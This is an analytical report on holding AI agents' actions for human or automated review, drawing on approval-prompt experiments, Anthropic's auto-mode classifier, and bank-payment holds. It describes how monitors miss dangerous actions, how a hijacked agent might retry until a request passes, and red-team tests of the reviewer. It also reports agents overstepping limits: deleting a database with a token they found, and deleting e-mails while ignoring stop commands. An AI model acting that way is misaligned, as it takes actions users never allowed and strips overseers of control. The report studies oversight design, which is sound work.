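*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller account of the same experiment, shows that the veto had clear advantages in other respects. Operators who had it got the best overall scores and kept the drones waiting least. However, they answered their commanders' questions about as slowly as operators with the basic version, which suggests they had little attention to spare. The software fired for them, but they had to work to keep track of it. Operators' own ratings of their workload didn't differ significantly between versions.

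The same report also measured why drones were left waiting. Between 63 and 72 per cent of the waiting time arose because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed anything, and only 5 to 11 per cent because the operator was busy with another drone. A longer veto window helps a busy reviewer but does much less for one who doesn't know there is something to review.

None of the four versions required the operator to approve each shot the software proposed, so the experiment doesn't compare a veto with consent directly. Cummings and Mitchell describe two earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues that made that comparison, with up to four drones. Consent gave better performance and awareness than a veto in one experiment, and there was no difference in the other. Another simulator experiment, with pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither, also found no significant difference.

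Consent can fail for the same reasons as a veto. In one experiment, 30 pilots flew eight simulated descents in which an air traffic instruction conflicted with their goals or the automated systems carried it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the problem and let the system continue, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. A system asked to tidy up some files can similarly go further than expected and delete a database.

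A person with a veto also has to decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), for a proposed system in which aircraft would have more freedom to choose their routes and controllers would handle the exceptions. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for evidence may leave too little time to act.

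### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask most users for approval before it ran a command. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscriptions. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this check with human reviewers.

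A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project that existed only for its study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

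The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89 per cent).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little to the automated check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed (about 5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands. Six is a small number, but the difference in refusal rates suggests that the testers and the software tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others.

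Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check didn't get worse in longer sessions. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, and Wang and colleagues compare it to how people click past more than 90 per cent of some browser security warnings. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

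Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Cutting the number of prompts might keep reviewers catching 17 per cent of dangerous commands, which is still below the 22 per cent needed for a hold to be worthwhile in the earlier worked example.

### Prompts and plans in real use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of individual prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. On its own the figure doesn't prove much, because most prompts are probably for safe commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

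Users are much more critical of plans, which the agent writes before it starts work, and reject 39 per cent of them. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it is in ordinary language and concerns the result the user wants. Reviewing plans would also interrupt people less often. But many users who reject a plan probably just want a different approach, so this rejection rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step.

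The agent may also depart from its plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Approving a plan to "remove unused storage" doesn't establish that a particular volume is unused.

A hold doesn't protect users if it annoys them enough to turn it off, and many users avoid the approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have either used a mode that skips approval or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off.

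### How far to trust the result

People may be more careful with their own work than the testers were with an artificial project, where they had no data of their own to lose and some may have assumed that nothing could do real damage. Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making it the default. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent in this experiment, so the result means little without a measure of false alarms. Anthropic had measured false alarms separately, on its employees' real work, and found that the check blocked 0.4 per cent of safe actions.

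Anthropic's analysis of real sessions partly answers the objection about artificial projects. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4 per cent. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

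The experiment didn't test a compulsory wait either. Each prompt stayed on the screen until the tester answered it, so a tester could have taken ten minutes to think. Most testers who approved a dangerous command therefore had enough time to refuse it but didn't use that time.

### Whether a forced pause improves judgement

A designer could make reviewers wait, for example by disabling the approve button for ten seconds. This is a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick reaction so that people think more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. In medicine, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

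Early results were encouraging. Park and colleagues reported in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019) that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when its answers came slowly. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several forcing functions, including a wait. People accepted fewer of an AI system's wrong recommendations with these than with explanations alone.

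That result combines several designs, so it doesn't show that waiting alone works. People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy thinking hard (those with a high "need for cognition"), and a company can't assume that all its reviewers do.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The paper also cites research in which people became better at telling good information from bad when the software phrased its assessment as a question.

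Some of the difference may come from what people can do during the pause. Someone waiting for an AI system's answer can work out their own in the meantime. A reviewer who has already seen a request to delete volume 7f3a and must wait ten seconds to approve it can only reread the identifier or look at another window. The pause would be more useful if the screen showed that the volume held 40,000 bookings and that somebody had changed one of them a minute ago.

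Even good information may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company used the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. The person and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They failed in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online basket. In that case, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the basket contained two.

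For the last study, the team designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, a display that makes reviewers quicker and more confident without making them more accurate could lead people at a company to overestimate how safe it is.

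A ten-second pause on each of 50 prompts adds more than eight minutes to a session, which gives users another reason to switch approval off. Pauses make more sense for the few actions that a company has already identified as hard to undo.

### Six hundred actions an hour

Suppose an agent requests 600 actions an hour and one reviewer spends a minute on each. A reviewer who works without a break can check 60 an hour, or 10 per cent of the requests. The backlog is 540 requests after one hour and 4,320 after eight.

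If actions go ahead when their hold runs out, unchecked actions start taking effect after one hour with a one-hour hold and after 48 hours with a 48-hour hold. From then on, 540 of them take effect every hour with either hold. A longer hold doesn't raise the share that the reviewer sees, because requests keep arriving ten times as fast as one person can deal with them.

Other expiry rules protect the company better but reduce what it gets from the agent. If requests stay held until someone approves them, the agent can complete only 60 actions an hour, however fast it works. If requests lapse without approval, nine out of ten actions never happen, including useful ones.

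A longer hold does help when requests come in bursts. If the agent makes its 600 requests between eight and nine in the morning and then stops, the reviewer needs ten hours to check them. A twelve-hour hold would be long enough, but a one-hour hold would let most of them through unchecked.

Reviewers can also check a dangerous request and miss the danger. If a reviewer sees a random 10 per cent of requests and refuses 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones among them, they stop about 1.4 per cent of all dangerous requests. Spending 30 seconds on each request would double the number of checks, but it wouldn't stop any more dangerous requests if the reviewer then caught them half as often.

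The company could hire more reviewers, but it would need ten working at once to keep up with this one agent, and more to cover breaks and nights. It might then be cheaper to have people do the work themselves.

Choosing which requests the reviewer sees is usually better than sampling them at random. Suppose six of the 600 are dangerous. A random sample of 60 would contain fewer than one of them on average, whereas 60 requests that software picked out as suspicious might include five. The reviewer would have a realistic chance to stop most of the dangerous requests. But the company would be relying on the software to find them, and nobody would review the one it missed.

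How well a system identifies its own doubtful cases can matter more than its average accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. If the lower share applied to the 600 requests, people would have to make 178 checks an hour, about three times what one reviewer can manage.

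Many companies avoid the problem by limiting how long agents run without human intervention. The same paper cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such limits become less practical as agents take on longer jobs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve every action an agent takes in a long task. It recommends individual approval only for high-stakes actions, such as payments above a set value. For the rest, people would watch for exceptions or review overall results.

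### Reviewing at machine speed

Automated reviewers remove the capacity limit, because a company can run as many copies as it needs. If an AI model can judge a request in a few seconds, the hold only needs to last a few seconds instead of 48 hours.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on Claude Code's actions. Claude Code lets through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Everything else goes to a separate Claude model, which compares the action with a list of rules and the user's request. A quick first check gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower second check reasons about the case and may reverse that decision.

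| | Safe actions blocked | Real cases of overstepping missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this because an agent that kept stopping needlessly would be hard to use. A company with a valuable database might prefer the opposite trade-off and send the quick check's doubtful cases to a person. At 600 actions an hour, the quick check's 8.5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 51 false alarms, which one reviewer could just about handle.

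The 17 per cent comes from 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do something its user hadn't authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

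One reason Wang and colleagues give for keeping people involved is that whether an action is acceptable can depend on things the user never wrote down, and a better model can't supply information it doesn't have. In April 2026, they found no product that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Four months later, Anthropic made automated review the default, though with a person as a fallback. Anthropic's experiment doesn't refute their argument, because anyone who read the planted commands could see they were dangerous. Cases that depend on the user's private knowledge would be harder for the software to judge than those commands were, and easier for the user.

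A blocked agent can also try again. Anthropic's software sends the agent the reason for the refusal, with instructions to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If the automated check missed 11 per cent of dangerous requests, at least one of three independent attempts would get through about 30 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and Claude usually finds a safer way, but an agent under an attacker's control might keep looking for a version that passes.

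### Errors that the agent and its reviewer share

A reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it reviews. Claude Code's reviewer is also a Claude model, so it may misread a vague instruction in the same way as the agent. If both take "old customers" to mean everyone who joined before 2020, the reviewer will approve deleting the records of customers who still buy something every week.

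A model that reviews an agent may also be open to the same attack as the agent. A web page with hidden instructions could hijack the agent and then, as Wang and colleagues point out, the model that judges it. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. It removes what the agent has read and anything the agent has written to justify itself, so neither can mislead the reviewer directly.

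Because of this protection, a reviewer can't tell whether an agent that asks to cancel job abc123 looked up the job ID or made it up. In the PocketOS case, the deletion request alone might not have shown a reviewer that the volume held the live database. The reviewer might still have stopped the deletion, because Anthropic's default rules target irreversible destruction and the company wants the check to catch agents that use a password they happen to find.

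We can't tell from Anthropic's figures how many errors the two models share. The automated check missed a larger share of the agent's real mistakes than of the simulated data leaks, as one would expect if the agent and its reviewer make similar judgments about which actions are acceptable. But the real mistakes may have been less obvious. All 52 had also been noticed by an employee or found in a later review, so the sample excludes any mistake that everybody missed. A more direct test would give the same set of mistakes to reviewers built on several companies' models and compare what each one missed.

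Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses in the automated check by inserting simulated attacks into recordings of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the check, the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, provides limited evidence about the reviewer because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded with no extra safeguards.

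### What people still decide

With automated review, people spend more of their effort setting rules than judging individual actions. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the reviewer's instructions, including how to tell whether a user has given permission. Users can change which systems count as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to allow. A company's administrators can turn auto mode off. Someone who sets these rules has far more influence than someone who answers prompts, but a mistake in a rule affects every action it covers. If a company lists its whole cloud account as trusted, the reviewer may let an agent copy customer records to a folder that every contractor can open.

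People also decide the cases that the software hands back. These will tend to be difficult, and the person who receives them won't have been following the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at taking over. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them keep doing some of the underlying work. They also warn that careless approvals could end up in the training data for later models.

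Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for important changes to live systems. An experiment in which people missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands casts some doubt on this advice. It could still be good advice if the reviewer owns the data, understands the system and has only two or three decisions to make that day. The testers had none of these advantages, so we can't tell from their results how well such a reviewer would do.

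A company can test whether its reviewers are able to use the time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse or change a proposal. It also suggests planting faulty proposals among the real ones and having software block any that a reviewer approves. If nearly all approvals take two seconds, that could mean reviewers aren't checking the proposals.

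The planted proposals should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a reviewer may learn to spot an obvious test while still approving the wrong customer's refund. The company should run the same test on its review software, and on the software and human reviewers together. If people improve the software's results as little as they did in Anthropic's experiment, the company could take them off routine prompts and keep them available for the cases the software refers to them.

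## Escalation to someone who can stop the action

When review software refers a doubtful action to a person, this helps only if that person answers in time and has the authority to refuse. Banks face the same problem when they suspect that a customer is about to pay a fraudster. They must also decide what happens to the payment if nobody can confirm or rule out the suspicion.

### From a hold to a decision

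Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, it requests a payment of £80,000 to a supplier, using new bank details that arrived by e-mail the day before. Getting a decision from a person takes six steps, and each can fail in a different way.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software notices a large payment to a new account | The agent pays in ten parts, each too small to notice |
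| Suspend | The payment system holds the money | The software sends a warning but lets the payment continue |
| Notify | The finance manager's phone rings | The warning goes to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends |
| Hand over the evidence | The manager sees the e-mail, the old bank details and the supplier's usual phone number | The manager sees only the amount and the agent's explanation |
| Decide | The manager checks with the supplier and makes a decision | The supplier is closed until Monday, or the manager can't refuse payments this large |
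| Resume or cancel | The payment system carries out the decision | The decision comes too late, or the agent submits the cancelled payment again |

An unreachable manager is the easiest of these failures to fix, because the software can ring a deputy after 20 minutes. If the manager and the deputy each answer 70 per cent of the time at that hour, and whether one answers doesn't depend on whether the other does, at least one will answer about 91 per cent of the time.

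Lack of authority is harder to fix by adding people. Singapore's state retirement fund, the CPF, lets members name up to two trusted contacts who receive copies of notices about important transactions, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. These copies don't stop a withdrawal, so a son who sees that his mother is emptying her account still has to reach her, or someone at the fund, before the money leaves.

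### What happens if nobody answers

If the company holds the £80,000 payment for six hours and nobody responds by eight in the morning, the expiry rule determines who bears the consequences.

| Expiry rule | If the payment is genuine | If it is a fraud | Who bears the cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It proceeds | The supplier gets the money six hours late | The company may lose £80,000 | Mainly the company |
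| It is cancelled | The supplier gets nothing until somebody makes a new request | The company keeps its money | The supplier, and the company if it owes a late fee |
| It stays held | The supplier waits until somebody answers | The company keeps its money | The same people, for as long as the silence lasts |

If a late payment costs the company £200 in fees and goodwill, stopping an unanswered payment is the better rule once more than about one in 400 such requests is fraudulent. For a £40 refund, where a delay might cost £2 in complaints, the threshold is nearly one in 20. A company could therefore sensibly let small refunds proceed when no one answers, and stop large payments to new accounts.

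A fraudster who knows that unanswered payments go through also has a reason to act at night. The other two rules, cancelling the request or holding it until someone answers, remove that advantage. Cancellation works badly with an agent that keeps trying, because each new request is another chance for the payment to get past the check. Holding the request avoids this, but it lets a manager block a payment indefinitely by ignoring it.

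The same choice arises when the checking software fails. In Tallam's design, an action proceeds only if every relevant control confirms it, so a crashed control blocks the action, as a sleeping manager does under the third rule.

### Britain's four-day payment delay

British banks deal with many cases of authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) puts consumers' losses at £460 million in 2023. Stopping these payments early matters because most of the money doesn't come back. Frontier Economics found that the receiving banks returned only 16 per cent of the total value of claims made since October 2024.

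The Treasury's policy note on *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* says that banks needed more time to contact the customer or others about suspicious payments. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to hold such a payment for up to four business days. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the procedure. For a payment that a customer orders on a Monday, it works like this:

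1. By the end of Tuesday, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It needs facts, not speculation, and an unusual payment isn't necessarily a suspicious one.
2. By the same deadline, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything the customer needs to do. It shouldn't do so if it comes to suspect the customer too, or if the law forbids it.
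3. The bank can use the time only to contact the customer, the police or others who can help it decide. Once it is satisfied, it must send the payment at once.
4. By the end of Friday, the bank must send the payment or refuse it.

The regulations give banks more time but no new right to refuse a payment. Some consultation respondents asked what a bank should do if it was still suspicious on the fourth day but had learned nothing new. The Financial Conduct Authority replied that the ordinary conditions for refusing a payment still applied. A refusal may not help, because a customer who trusts the fraudster can pay from an account at another bank. The guidance therefore lets banks use the delay to talk the customer out of the payment.

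This power would cover only some of an AI agent's mistakes. If the agent acts on a forged invoice, the bank can suspect the forger. If the agent pays a genuine supplier twice, there is no fraud to suspect, so the bank can't use the four days. Larger businesses can also agree with their bank that the delay rules won't apply to them.

Customers don't always give good information when asked. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) describes the Financial Conduct Authority's review of how six payment firms handled romance fraud, in which a criminal pretends to be in a relationship with the victim. Some of the firms' systems deferred high-risk payments, but 42 per cent of victims hid the real reason for the payment when asked, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Publishes Findings on Banks' Response to Romance Fraud* (2025).

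An agent that has read a forged invoice is unreliable for a different reason. It will report the invoice's false claim that the supplier has changed banks. The finance manager needs evidence that the fraudster couldn't have supplied, such as a phone call to the number the company already had on file.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

A British bank that delays a payment has to cover any resulting interest and charges, such as a late fee on a credit card, even if it ends up refusing the payment. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. Letting a scam payment through usually costs the bank much more. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money is liable for half. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that in the scheme's first 18 months, victims recovered £316 million, or 88 per cent of the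 losses it covered.

For a £10,000 payment, then, a bank risks thousands of pounds by wrongly sending it and perhaps a £12 late fee by wrongly delaying it. An honest customer suffers most of the harm from an unnecessary delay. A company that runs an AI agent can create the opposite imbalance if it rewards its finance team for paying quickly and never asks who approved a bad payment.

Nobody has isolated how much the delays have saved. The value of scams within the UK's main instant payment system was about 21 per cent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Frontier Economics considers compulsory reimbursement a key reason, partly because losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates. Some of those firms might have improved anyway after an unusually bad year. The power to delay payments began in the same month as reimbursement, and Frontier's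 evaluation didn't assess the effect of the delays separately.

Some fraud may also have moved elsewhere. Annual losses from international scams, which neither set of rules covers, were £39 million higher in 2025 than in 2023.

There is even less information about legitimate payments that banks delayed by mistake. Eight firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments, but firms didn't supply comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine. The Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to record the length of each delay and whether they completed or refused the payment. As of November 2024, it had not proposed a permanent system for collecting this information. These records wouldn't fully show which delayed payments were genuine, because a bank can complete a fraudulent payment or refuse a genuine one.

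Complaints are a weak substitute. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported relatively few about delays. That is mildly reassuring, but people whose money arrives two days late may not complain formally. Businesses have more to lose from delays. One payment firm worried that a single mistaken delay to a company's payroll could leave every employee unpaid.

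### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's police can block payments even when the victim insists on making them. Under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, they can order banks to restrict a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. According to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025), the police must believe the order is necessary to protect someone likely to give money to a scammer. They consider whether the person has already paid and is still in contact with the scammer, and use the orders only as a last resort.

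Marketing-Interactive reported that the proposed orders would cover scams conducted mainly online or by phone, but not cheating in person. Each order lasts up to 30 days. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that the police can renew it up to five times, for a maximum of about 180 days, and that people can still withdraw money for living expenses. They can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the Commissioner's decision is final, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025*.

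The police have rarely used this power. They had issued two orders by 21 August 2025 (Fintech News Singapore) and 14 by 24 March 2026 (Mothership, 2026). By comparison, Singapore had 37,308 scam cases in 2025 (The Star, *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025*, 2026).

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) covers the first 12 orders. By 15 February 2026, the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, two had reached the limit on extensions, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved it. The ministry describes none of the orders as a mistake, but 12 cases are too few to show how often mistakes happen.

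Mothership reported that a woman kept sending money to a scammer until the police issued an order on 10 July. One of her daughters said that without the order, her 83-year-old father might not have been able to have heart surgery in January. The daughter also said her mother still didn't realise the man was a scammer. Even with all five extensions, an order from 10 July would have run out in early January. If a victim never accepts that she is being scammed, her family has to use those six months to protect the money in some other way.

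The ministry's figures don't include the money these orders saved. Warnings seem to have prevented large losses. In the first half of 2025, before the Act took effect, text messages to more than 14,200 people flagged by banks helped avert S$145 million in losses, according to Fintech News Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) reports savings of more than $38 million from a two-month operation, or roughly $63,000 per attempt. These totals depend on an estimate of what the victims would otherwise have sent, but they suggest that most people stop once warned, which would explain why the police issue so few orders.

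Some scammers avoid bank transfers. In at least 131 cases in 2025, victims handed over gold bars, which the authorities find harder to track. A restriction order can stop someone from withdrawing money to buy gold, but not from giving away gold they already have.

Singapore passed another law in September 2026 that lets police order banks to disable accounts linked to scams. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of parliament worried that innocent people would lose access to their accounts. For those people, a quick way to correct a mistake may matter more than the legal threshold for the order.

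### When agents ask for help

An AI agent can ask for help before it acts, whereas a scam victim seldom asks the bank to hold a payment. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how often its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for help. The study defined a turn as the period from when Claude started working until it stopped. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 per cent, according to Cosmic, a software company. Claude asked less than half as often on the simplest tasks.

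The most common reasons for stopping had little to do with danger:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect test results or diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
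| To ask for missing login details or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11 per cent of these stops were requests for approval. An agent could ask its user to choose between two page layouts and then delete a database without asking. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had a problem with login details, one of the usual reasons Claude stops, but it found a token and used it instead of asking.

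Claude classified these reasons itself, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To judge whether agents escalate well, researchers would need to know how many dangerous actions the agents took without asking, which a count of the times they asked can't show.

Experienced users gave Claude more freedom but also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic thinks users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

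That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users prevented more harm. Someone who approves every step can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt. Users also often interrupted just to add information or hurry Claude along. Among Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

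A company could instruct its agent to escalate. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, propose that an agent check several layers of rules before any action with serious consequences, then proceed, correct itself or ask a person. They acknowledge that a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. An agent might therefore refer an £80,000 payment to the finance manager on Friday and send an identical one on Saturday. The company would still need a hold in the payment system, in addition to the agent's own requests for help.

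### When a stop command comes too late

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost e-mails to an agent that she couldn't stop from her phone. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her home computer, to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting messages anyway. She told it several times to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

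This is Yue's own account, which she posted on X with screenshots of the conversation. She thought the agent had lost her original instruction when its software shortened a long conversation to fit the model's memory. This would explain why it started deleting, but not why it ignored her later messages.

A stop command in a chat is only another message for the model to read. The software may not deliver it until the current step finishes, and the model may not obey it. Shutting down the program doesn't depend on the model, but Yue had to be near the computer to do it. Cutting off the agent's access to the mail account would also have worked, and she might have been able to do that from her phone. Singapore's CPF offers a similar control, a "Safety Switch" that lets members aged 55 and over immediately block online access and withdrawals if they suspect a scam.

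Even a stop button that always works may be pressed too late. The script that Claude Code wrote in September 2026 deleted about 470 files a second, so a user who took ten seconds to notice and react would have lost about 4,700 files. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the database, and stopping the agent after the hosting company had accepted that request would not have prevented the deletion.

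A right to interrupt works only if somebody notices the danger while some of the harm can still be prevented. A hold imposed beforehand delays the action's effect, but if the action goes ahead automatically when the hold ends, somebody still has to interrupt it, though they have more time to do so. If the mail service had kept Yue's deleted messages for 30 days, she would not have needed to rush to her computer.

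### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, is mostly about the right to interrupt. Providers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to override a high-risk system and stop it safely, and also to understand what it can do, watch for problems and guard against trusting it too much. The article sets no general waiting period before a system acts and no deadline for a person to respond.

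Article 14 of the EU AI Act imposes a hold in one case. When a remote biometric system, such as a network of face-recognition cameras, identifies someone, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If they don't respond, the hold stays in place. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

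These rules don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. An agent that pays a company's bills or tidies its cloud account usually falls outside both groups.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act would normally cover a recruitment agent that rejects job applicants. Suppose the agent sends 300 rejections overnight, while the only person who can stop it is asleep. The company has the stop button that Article 14 requires, but the article also requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. A regulator could conclude that the company should have held the rejections until morning or kept someone on duty, although the Act doesn't explicitly require either.

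## Waiting periods before stronger AI models are used

An AI developer can use a new model internally long before releasing it to customers, partly to help build the next model. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a compulsory wait before this internal use begins. Testers could use the wait to find out whether the model is safe. The wait would also slow the development of successive models, giving people more time to prepare even if every model passes its tests.

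### Amodei's proposed law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible US law on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The law would include a waiting period in response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help make better AI models. Companies already do this in modest ways, such as by having a model write code that filters training data. In the extreme case, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor would then do the same. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

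In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes a passage that describes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities. A government agency could extend the period substantially.

By itself, this rule would only postpone the model's use, but other parts of the outline would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Together, the delay and the power to block resemble merger review, where the waiting period gives officials time to build a case that could block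 the merger.

### Anthropic's own waits

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted two much weaker measures. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to improve later ones. It has also delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic will spend the six weeks improving the next model's alignment and protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No particular incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if the work hasn't gone well enough by January. Over 100 additional staff are moving to safety and security work. But Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei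 says smaller-scale research continues and will "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. Anthropic could also shorten or drop it, because no law requires it.

### Why six weeks may become three days

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of AI progress, which it used to estimate how far each wait would push back later milestones. Lifland gives the median results:

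| Wait | How often it applies | Estimated delay |
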